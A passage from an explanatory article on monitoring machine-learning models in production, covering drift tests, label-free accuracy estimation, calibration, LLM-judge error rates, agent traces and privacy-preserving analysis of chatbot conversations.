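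*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared an MMD test with separate KS tests on each column, using a 137.5-million-row table from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, with artificial drift added. For the stronger drift, MMD detected 80.4% of the affected segments and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. The KS tests raised an alarm on every segment, drifted or not, because some columns behaved like identification numbers and naturally differed between the samples. Leaving out those columns would have made the comparison fairer. The records also included an artificial outcome, so the 80.4% doesn't show how well MMD works on inputs alone. MMD could not reliably detect drift that altered less than 0.6% of the rows.

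### Whether drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy

Naveed and colleagues note that teams use data drift as a stand-in for model performance because outcomes are often unavailable. This works only if drift alarms and drops in accuracy tend to occur together.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. The study covered 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, which a model examined for 14 conditions. The researchers repeatedly compared two samples of 500 images from different months, using a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on a compressed version of each image together with the model's outputs. They measured the model's performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random image with a condition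 above a random image without it.

The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The AUROC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed, so an operator who took the alarm as a sign of falling accuracy would have been wrong, at least by that measure. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions. The stable score shows only that the model still worked on those conditions, and the hospital had good reason to ask whether they were still the right ones to cover.

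Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images per sample, their test detected the change when an extra 5% of the images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed an extra 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended on sample size. When they added male patients, the test reached significance at an extra 40% with 4,000 images, but never with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect enough X-rays for a useful test.

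*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of harmless drift. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on later records in half-year batches. Its performance hardly fell, yet several standard drift detectors raised more alarms than the researchers' own method. Retraining the model after each of those alarms would have helped the hospital little.

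A drift test can also miss a change that makes a model less accurate. Researchers collected the photographs in CIFAR-10.1 to resemble those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The two sets look much alike, but models do worse on the newer one. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried a version of MMD on 50 of the new images at a time, and it raised an alarm in only 5% of trials. They had set the test to allow false alarms 10% of the time, so it did no better than chance.

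More data might have revealed that shift, but it would not reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the extra defaults after rents rose. Pullu and colleagues used public test data with this kind of drift, in which the rule for the outcome changes three times. If such a rule reversed, a model that had always been right would always be wrong, with no change in the inputs.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

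Some recent methods try to ignore harmless drift. D3M, from a 2025 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, generates many slightly different versions of the model's final layer that are plausible given the training data, and measures how often their predictions differ from the main model's. If they differ much more on new records than they did on familiar ones, the model's predictions on the new records are probably less reliable, and D3M raises an alarm. In three standard tests, it detected between 69% and 99% of the harmful shifts with 50 records, and between 38% and 89% with 10.

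*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 existing drift detectors a harder test, with seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. The models were a recent type that predicts from a table of examples without separate training for each task. One detector based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) caught most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless ones. On a data set about adults' incomes, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, but 12 of the 15 detectors still raised an alarm every time.

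That paper's new detector, CALD, briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new records while still giving the right answers for some older ones. On familiar data the two goals conflict, so the model gets worse at the older records. If the model can do both easily, the new data are probably unfamiliar. The better version of CALD detected at least 99% of cases for six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% for the other, but it raised an alarm every time on two of the harmless shifts.

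These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned CALD's settings using data they knew had shifted, although fixed settings gave similar results on average. The term "harmless" is also generous, since it covers any loss of accuracy up to 4.8 percentage points. A lender would probably want an alert if its model wrongly classified another 4% of applicants.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a monitor of this kind can't perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts. The change in accuracy depends on how many records move into or out of the areas where the model makes mistakes. Without outcomes, the monitor can't locate those areas, so it also reacts to movement elsewhere. The method doesn't cover concept drift.

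In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made six changes to the internal numbers that two chest X-ray models compute from each image, all chosen so that they could not affect the outputs. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six changes, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. Across 30 changes to the images themselves, such as blur and brightness, the alarm rates were 97% for the monitor of the internal numbers and 52% for the monitor of the outputs. Neither of the two signals taken from the internal numbers predicted the damage to the models' probabilities better than guessing the average damage.

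For the lender, an input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. If the PSI for income reaches 0.13, someone should first rule out a data fault, then find out who the new applicants are and check how similar people have repaid past loans. If the lender has few such loans, it has little evidence of how accurate the model is for these applicants, and could send their applications to a loan officer until it has more.

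## Predictions, confidence and accuracy

A model's predictions are available as soon as its inputs are, and there are fewer of them to check. The lender has 20 features for each applicant but only one score. To find out whether the scores are right, the lender needs either outcomes or assumptions to use in their place.

### Outputs before any outcomes arrive

The lender can compare this month's scores with a baseline using the same tests as for inputs, such as the population stability index. If a model returns a class instead of a probability, its operators can track the share of cases in each class. These checks catch crude faults well. For example, if software starts replacing missing debts with zero, the predicted default probabilities will fall, and a histogram of scores may show the drop the same day.

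A histogram of scores does not show who received each score. Suppose the cutoff is 10%, and one fault lowers the scores of 500 applicants from 12% to 8% while another raises the scores of 500 others from 8% to 12%. The histogram does not change, but 1,000 applicants are now on the wrong side of the cutoff.

The distribution of a model's predictions can also shift because the model is working correctly. For example, a payment company's model might flag 80% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. When 1% of payments are fraudulent, the model flags about 1.8% of all payments. If the share of fraudulent payments doubles to 2%, the model flags about 2.6%.

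The company can also run this calculation backwards to estimate how much fraud there is from the share of flagged payments. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies this kind of problem. Label shift means that an outcome becomes more or less common, while the cases with each outcome look the same as before. If fraudsters also change their methods, so that the model catches only 60% of fraud, it will flag 2.2% of payments, and the company would estimate fraud at 1.5% instead of the true 2%.

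Many models also provide a confidence score, usually the probability they assign to the class they predict. A fall in average confidence suggests that more cases are borderline or unfamiliar. However, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident. When some classes are rare, they are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones.

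### Scoring predictions against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that were right. Accuracy is uninformative when one outcome is rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 96% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Teams therefore also measure precision (the share of predicted defaults that happen) and recall (the share of actual defaults that the model predicted). The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

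A model that predicts a number needs a different measure, such as the average size of its errors. If a courier's model predicts delivery times of 30, 40 and 50 minutes and the parcels take 35, 38 and 59, the average size of the error is 5.3 minutes. If early arrivals count as negative, the parcels are 4 minutes late on average, so the model predicts times that are too short on average.

Error rates also vary by chance. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, describe the control chart, a tool from factory quality control. A common rule raises an alarm when the share of faults in a batch is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. Of 1,000 loans scored at 7%, the lender expects 70 defaults with a standard deviation of about 8, so the limit is 94, and the 110 defaults after the rise in rents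 would set off the alarm. In a batch of only 100 such loans, the limit is about 15, so 11 defaults would not set it off, even though the default rate is the same.

These limits assume that loans default independently, which is doubtful. If a large employer closes, many borrowers may struggle to repay at once, so the lender should probably set wider limits. It should also correct for testing every month. In simulations for *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), a scheme that tested repeatedly without such a correction raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) instead puts bounds around a running average score, and these bounds hold, with high probability, at every step.

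An overall error rate can hide a failure in one segment, such as self-employed applicants, but error rates in small segments are noisy. Among 60 loans scored at a 7% risk of default, the lender expects about four defaults, and chance will usually produce between one and eight. If the true risk were 11%, the expected number would be about seven, still within that range. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same problem in audits, where fixed thresholds produce false alarms for small groups and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes adapting the test to the group's size and calculating the smallest difference it could detect.

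### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. To check this, the lender sorts its loans by score and compares predicted with actual defaults. For one month's 6,000 approved loans, the results might be:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000 | 60 | 66 | 2.2% |
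| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 116 | 5.8% |
| 7% | 1,000 | 70 | 110 | 11.0% |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps between predicted and actual rates, weighting each band by its share of the loans:

$$ECE=\frac{3000}{6000}\times 0.2\%+\frac{2000}{6000}\times 0.8\%+\frac{1000}{6000}\times 4.0\%\approx 1.0\%$$

The average error is only one percentage point, but defaults in the riskiest band are 57% higher than predicted, so the lender should check the bands as well as the average.

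Good calibration is also not enough. A model that gave each of these borrowers a risk of 4.9%, the overall default rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Poor calibration is often easy to repair, though. The lender can fit a correction that turns a score of 7% into 11% without changing how the model ranks applicants.

### A year behind

Suppose rents rise in March. The lender won't have complete outcomes for its March loans until the following March. Over those 12 months it makes 12,000 loans in the 7% band, and at a true risk of 11% they will produce 480 more defaults than expected. Even a perfect test on complete outcomes would come too late for these loans. When the alarm goes off, the lender has complete outcomes for only one month of loans made under the new conditions to retrain the model on.

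Early outcomes can shorten the wait, but they are easy to misread. A borrower can default in month three, but confirming that a borrower has not defaulted takes the full year. If the lender counted only loans with a known outcome, the default rate after three months would be 100%. The lender should instead compare the share of all March loans that default within three months with the same share for earlier loans.

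### Estimating accuracy from confidence

While it waits, the lender can estimate how often the model is right from the model's own probabilities. Take four applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and let the model predict repayment whenever the probability is above 0.5. (The lender's rule for approving loans is much stricter, but the question here is whether the prediction is right.) The model predicts repayment for the first three applicants. It predicts default for the fourth, and the probability that this is correct is 0.60. The expected accuracy is therefore

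$$\frac{0.95+0.90+0.70+0.60}{4}\approx 0.79$$

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues prove that this average confidence matches the model's accuracy on average if the model is calibrated on the current data. The accuracy of a single batch will still differ from the estimate by chance. With this mix of probabilities, it would be within about 7.5 percentage points of the estimate in 95% of batches of 100 applicants, and within about 3.4 points in 95% of batches of 500.

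Now let rents rise, so that the true repayment probabilities fall to 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.20. The applicants' features stay the same, so the model returns the same four probabilities and the estimate stays at 0.79. The true expected accuracy is now

$$\frac{0.85+0.75+0.45+0.80}{4}\approx 0.71$$

The prediction of default has become more reliable and the three predictions of repayment less so.

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends this idea to other measures. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, start with a model whose probabilities are calibrated, if necessary by correcting them on older cases with known outcomes. They then divide the new cases by predicted class and add up the probabilities in each group. For the four applicants, before rents rise, this gives:

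| | Expected to repay | Expected to default |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts repayment | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| Model predicts default | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The expected accuracy is again (2.55 + 0.60)/4, or 0.79. But the table also shows that the model would identify only 0.60 of the 1.05 expected defaults, a recall of about 57%. Dividing expected numbers gives only a rough estimate of recall for four applicants, but it adds very little error in batches of 100 or more.

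The same team tested CBPE on eight tabular datasets, in batches of 500. On data similar to the training data, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.01 to 0.41 percentage points. On shifted data, the error was below two points for five of the eight models, 3.6 points for a model that predicted diabetes and 6.2 for one that predicted hypertension. The error was 31.6 points for a model trained on data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. Its estimated accuracy was about 90%, but its actual accuracy was 58.6%.

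The paper describes these figures as mean absolute errors, but chance alone moves the accuracy of a batch of 500 by a percentage point or more. The smallest figures must therefore be averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The estimate for a single batch would often be off by another point or so.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), described in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), estimates a model's accuracy on new cases from the share whose confidence scores exceed a threshold. It does not treat the scores as probabilities. If the model is right on 900 out of 1,000 cases with known outcomes, the threshold is the confidence level that exactly 900 of them exceed, say 0.72. If 820 out of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The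 estimate holds as long as the share of cases above the threshold continues to match the share the model gets right, even if they are not the same cases.

ATC's average error was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on most of the image and text collections that Garg and colleagues tried. It was larger, up to about 18 points, when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of object within familiar categories. ATC was usually several times more accurate than average confidence. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found the opposite on simulated data that they built to be calibrated, where ATC underestimated accuracy more as the data shifted further. Which method is better seems to depend largely on how well calibrated the model is.

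### Adjusting for new inputs

Importance weighting reuses old cases with known outcomes. If applicants under 25 have gone from 10% to 25% of the total, the lender counts each old case from that group 2.5 times and every other old case 0.83 times. It then calculates the model's accuracy on the weighted cases.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine this with CBPE in a method called PAPE. They train a second model to distinguish old records from new ones, and use its outputs to calculate the weights. They recalibrate the original model's probabilities on the weighted old cases, then add them up as in CBPE. They prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is no larger than the calibration error that remains on the new data.

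Białek and colleagues compared the methods on 959 combinations of models and US census data, in batches of 2,000. The table shows the average error divided by the amount the result typically varies by chance.

| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
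| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

ATC was barely better than assuming that nothing had changed when estimating accuracy, and worse when estimating F1. PAPE consistently beat importance weighting, but by a modest margin of about 7% for accuracy. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, whose monitoring software includes CBPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Limits of estimation without outcomes

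All these methods depend on assumptions about what has changed. Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy on new data can't be calculated unless those assumptions also determine how outcomes relate to inputs.

In a hypothetical example, half of a lender's applicants have high debts. In the past, 20% of this group defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. The model predicts that everyone will repay, so it is 87.5% accurate. If the share with high debts rises to 60% and the default rate within each group stays the same, 14% of the new applicants will default and the model's accuracy will fall to 86%.

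But label shift could also explain the rise. In the past, 80% of defaulters had high debts, compared with about 46% of those who repaid. If those shares are unchanged and 60% of all applicants now have high debts, then 42% of applicants must be defaulters, and the model would be only 58% accurate. The inputs and predictions are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these can be right in both. A loan officer might find a default rate of 42% absurd, but only because of what they know about lending.

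The same ambiguity arises when data pipelines break. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, match new records to similar old ones in order to estimate a loss of performance and find the features responsible. Matching of this kind works if a fault has altered the records but not the outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested both matching and importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one scenario, customers really had become less active. In another, a failed database join had set the recorded activity of half of them to zero. These were the average errors in the estimated F1 score:

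| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred at once, the two methods did worse than assuming nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each known fault and the population change together on old cases with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults, but engineers must know which part of the pipeline has failed.

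Medical images present similar difficulties. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested CBPE, ATC and related methods on chest X-rays. Estimates of accuracy were off by about 0.7 percentage points on images from the same source as the training data, and by about five points on images from other sources. All the methods performed poorly when the researchers varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. That range is extreme, but the share of patients with an illness does change in practice, for example during an epidemic.

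Some newer methods aim to reduce errors caused by poor calibration. Li and colleagues calibrate each class separately and combine several kinds of confidence score. This reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks across several collections of natural and medical images. Flühmann and colleagues found no conclusive benefit from class-by-class calibration in preliminary tests, so the gain may not carry over to every model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a method that uses each class's share of the training data as its reference. Most of its errors were below ten percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a gradual decline.

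### What a labelled sample buys

When someone can establish the truth on request, checking a random sample avoids these assumptions. If a radiologist rereads 400 randomly chosen X-rays and agrees with the model on 360, the model's accuracy is about 90%, with a 95% margin of error of three percentage points. With 100 X-rays, the margin is about six points. The method works just as well after concept drift or a pipeline fault, provided that the radiologist is right. For the ASSISTments model, 100 labelled cases would typically have given a range of about 49% to 68%, which is wide but excludes the estimate of 90%.

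If the probabilities are calibrated, however, the average confidence score estimates accuracy without the wait for labels. It varies no more than an average of the same number of right-or-wrong results. A hospital could therefore compute the confidence-based estimate every day and check it against a labelled sample every month.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines a model's predictions with a labelled sample. In its simplest form, the method takes the average prediction over all cases and corrects it by the average error in the sample. If a model predicts that 4% of payments are fraudulent, but fraud in the sample is one percentage point higher than predicted, the corrected estimate is 5%. The margin of error is smaller than with the sample alone if the predictions are usually close to the truth. For loans, the margin would hardly shrink, because a predicted risk of 3% or 8% is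 a poor guide to whether a particular borrower will default.

A small sample of labels is also better suited to measuring a model than to training a replacement. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the inputs stay the same but random errors corrupt some of the outcomes. A few labels are enough to estimate the new accuracy, but a model retrained on them may fit the noise.

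Rare outcomes make random samples inefficient. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 400 random payments will contain about one fraud, far too few to estimate recall. The payment company can check more of the high-scoring payments and weight the results to compensate. It must still check some low-scoring payments, or it will never find the fraud that the model misses.

A radiologist can label an X-ray today, but the lender can't get labels this way because nobody yet knows which borrowers will default. Its staff could verify the incomes and debts of a random sample of applicants to test the model's inputs, but they have to wait for the loans' outcomes to measure its accuracy.

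## Prompts, responses and agent actions

People can grade a language model's reply as soon as it appears. An agent can take a bad action and still give a good reply, so its operators also need the trace, a record of the steps it took.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and one asks for a refund on a $40 kettle that arrived broken. The agent searches the shop's help pages, calls a software tool that issues refunds, and replies. The table below shows an imaginary trace of this run. Its fields follow *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording calls to models and tools. The format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for operational data. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

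| Step | Operational data | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | 900 tokens in, 30 out; 1.1 s | Customer's message; request to search for "refund broken item" |
| 2. Search | Source: help pages; 0.2 s | Search text; IDs and relevance scores of three pages |
| 3. Model call | 2,400 tokens in, 45 out; 1.3 s | Text of the pages; request to refund order 5518 |
| 4. Refund tool | Error: timeout; 30 s | Order 5518, $40; no result |
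| 5. Model call | 2,500 tokens in, 45 out; 1.2 s | Error message; request to try again |
| 6. Refund tool | No error; 0.8 s | Order 5518, $40; "refund issued" |
| 7. Model call | 2,600 tokens in, 60 out; 1.5 s | Reply: a $40 refund is on its way |

The trace also stores the name of the model and an identifier for the conversation.

The reply is polite and follows the shop's policy, but the payment system had already processed the refund at step 4 when the connection timed out, so the customer received $80. Nobody could tell this from the conversation alone. The trace contains two calls for the same order and amount, one with no known result, and the shop can confirm the double payment in its payment records.

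In an example log in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a planning agent splits a refund into a policy check, a call to the refund tool and a verification. The shop's agent could have avoided paying twice by checking the timed-out refund before trying again. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists many tools that record traces, such as MLflow and Langfuse. It also lists AgentRx, which is meant to find the step at which a run failed and classify the cause.

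### What a trace contains by default

The shop can keep three levels of record. Operational data are the cheapest and least sensitive. If the model's supplier charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, this run cost about 1.9 cents. It took 36 seconds, including 30 in the call that timed out. The shop can use such figures to detect outages and agents that repeat a step dozens of times, but not a refund of $400 instead of $40, which would take just as long and cost the same to process.

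To find a wrong amount, the shop needs the content, meaning the prompts, replies, retrieved pages, and each tool's inputs and outputs. Quality scores, such as a judge's grade for accuracy or a customer's thumbs-down, are a further level. Most scores depend on the content because the grader has to read it.

Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, recording software should not capture content unless the operator opts in. The rule covers the model's instructions, chat history, replies, search text, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that the content is often sensitive and bulky, that regulations may restrict its storage, and that the engineers who need operational data may have no right to see users' data. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting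 only a reference to it in the trace.

These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a new repository for the current version. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, an August 2026 post by TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, content capture was still opt-in. The opt-in setting is only a recommendation to people who write recording software. A product may have a different default, so the shop should check the product's settings.

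With the recommended default, the shop would see two refund calls and a timeout, but not whether both calls were for the same order. It also couldn't see which help page the agent used, so it might not discover that the agent was quoting an outdated policy.

### Grading live replies

Grading an agent's work with rules takes the fewest resources. The shop's software can flag any run in which the agent refunds an order twice or refunds more than the customer paid. It can check every conversation, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. Rules also can't determine whether an explanation is clear.

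Safety classifiers are models trained to recognise particular kinds of harmful text, such as threats. Operators can run them on replies before they are sent, so that software can block harmful ones. The classifiers are of little use against ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong delivery date, because these are not harmful in this sense.

An LLM judge can assess less clear-cut qualities. Its prompt might contain the conversation, the retrieved help pages, and questions such as whether the pages support every claim in the reply. Such questions are more useful than comparison with a single reference answer, because a refund and a replacement may both be right things to offer. They can also help to locate a fault. Naveed and colleagues point out that a poor answer may come from missing pages, irrelevant pages or bad use of good pages, so operators need to grade the search and the writing separately.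 To catch the double refund, the judge needs to see the tool calls as well as the final reply. Some systems also give it the model's written reasoning.

Customers also give feedback when they click a thumbs-down button or ask for a human. This feedback is hard to interpret because most customers probably click nothing, and some of those who do are rating the shop's refund policy rather than the reply. Few customers would report an error in their favor, such as receiving $80 they weren't owed.

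Human reviewers can check order records and use their knowledge of the business, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. If two experienced reviewers agree on only 85% of replies, the shop can't expect a judge to agree with either of them much more often than that.

Because reviewers and judges cost money, operators often grade only a sample, which can miss rare faults. If 20 of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations involve a double refund, a random 1% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one. A rule that runs on every trace would catch all 20, so the shop should use rules wherever it can describe the fault precisely and keep the samples for qualities that need judgement.

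### When faults are rare

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the share of replies that a judge approves is a biased measure of quality. One of its examples is a judge that rejects 10% of correct responses and approves 30% of incorrect ones. Suppose the shop uses such a judge on 10,000 replies, of which 1% are faulty:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
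|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reply | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good reply | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,060 | 8,940 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 10.6% of replies, more than ten times the true fault rate, and 93% of its flags are false alarms. Even if it flagged only 1% of good replies, 59% of its flags would be false alarms.

If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags, as the payment company could with fraud. Let $r$ be the share of all replies that the judge flags, $a$ the share of good replies that it flags, and $s$ the share of faulty replies that it flags. The true fault rate is then

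$$f=\frac{r-a}{s-a}=\frac{0.106-0.10}{0.70-0.10}=0.01$$

The correction gives the right answer here because the example uses the exact error rates. In practice the shop has to estimate them from replies that people have graded. If it measures the false-alarm rate on 500 good replies, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of 7.4% instead of 10%, the corrected fault rate would be 5%, and with 12.6% it would be negative. The measurements are therefore compatible with a fault rate anywhere from zero to about 5%.

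The shop would learn more about the fault rate by having people grade 500 random replies without the judge. If they found five faults, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The judge is more useful for finding faults. Someone who reads all 1,060 flagged replies will find 70 faults, compared with about 11 in the same number of random replies.

A judge may also make different errors on different models, which makes the models harder to compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates on one model apply to another, and notes that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias can make the worse one look better. Suppose the shop switches to a model whose style the judge rates more favorably, and the judge flags 8% of good replies instead of 10%. The share of flagged replies would fall from 10.6%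 to 8.6% even if the new model made exactly as many mistakes. The shop therefore needs to have people grade a fresh sample whenever it changes the agent's model or the judge.

### What developers report doing

The largest recent survey of agent developers is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026), a public survey that collected 1,340 responses over two weeks in November and December 2025. LangChain has a stake in the results because it makes software for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for tracing and evaluating them. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and about half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people.

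| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluation on test sets (offline) | 52.4% | not given |
| Evaluation of live traffic (online) | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

"Observability" covers any means of seeing what an agent is doing, so the 94% could include teams that only record errors and response times. The right-hand column is more relevant to monitoring because it covers only the 57% of respondents who had agents in production. The others had no live traffic to evaluate. If the percentages in that column have the same base, at least 27% of the respondents with deployed agents had detailed traces but did not evaluate live traffic. Some of them may read traces when a customer complains, but they do not systematically check the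 quality of the replies.

People who use LangChain's products, or who already care about tracing, were probably more likely to see and answer the survey, so its figures for tracing and evaluation are more likely too high than too low for agent developers in general. The gap between the two figures is more believable, since LangChain sells tools for both tracing and evaluation.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent account, by a team mostly from universities. They interviewed the developers of 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. When asked how they evaluated their agents, 74% of respondents chose human checks, 52% chose LLM judges and 42% chose rules.

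Only 31 people answered that question. A standard 95% confidence interval for human checks runs from about 59% to 90%, and the difference between judges and rules is only three people. The team recruited respondents partly through events at Berkeley and its own professional networks, so this sample isn't random either. The question also covers evaluation before launch, so the answers are a poor guide to how many teams grade live traffic.

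Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Reviewing that sample is the only way to find the faults the judge misses, but the sample has to be large. In the shop's example, 30 of the 8,940 replies that passed were faulty, so a reviewer would have to read about 300 of them to find one.

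Human checks were practical partly because the agents did little on their own. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served the organisation's own employees. In several cases the agent only suggested an action and an expert approved it. As agents take on longer tasks, people will be able to check a smaller share of their steps, and they may already check less than these 2025 figures suggest.

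There is little evidence on whether the monitoring works. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine reported one in live production. The evidence was especially weak for generative AI, where most of it came from vendors' claims.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies that run public chatbots also want to know what people use them for, and whether anyone is misusing them in ways that no existing rule covers. Reading private conversations would be intrusive, and there are too many to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its Claude models in bulk.

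In Clio, a language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are close together. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another model call removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see only the groups that are left, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

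Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, so a judge that graded them one at a time would probably have missed the pattern. Anthropic also used Clio to find kinds of conversation that its safety classifiers wrongly flagged or missed.

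The team checked 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions, but Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats and found that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65% of targeted chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. An outside audit that Anthropic commissioned for a later project had identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker.

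Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, propose an alternative based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and $M$ the system that summarises them. For any possible set of results $E$,

$$P(M(x)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(x')\in E)+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding someone's conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it forms groups, measures their sizes and counts the keywords in them. A language model then writes each description from the keywords alone. This method loses some detail, and the guarantee applies to each conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has had dozens on the same subject. Liu and colleagues work at Google, and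 Kairouz helped write both papers, so the team that criticized Clio overlaps with the team that developed Urania, its rival. The overlap doesn't invalidate the attack, but replication by others would help.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders use it. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading them. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations, though Claude itself judged what counted as consequential. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The teams could test their questions on a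 public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, where people do different things.

The pilot also excluded business accounts, so it would not have covered an agent like the shop's. OpenAI uses similar methods for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* states that automated tools categorised the messages and that the company's researchers did not read them. The company now also publishes regular aggregate figures on ChatGPT use as OpenAI Signals.

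### How much text to keep

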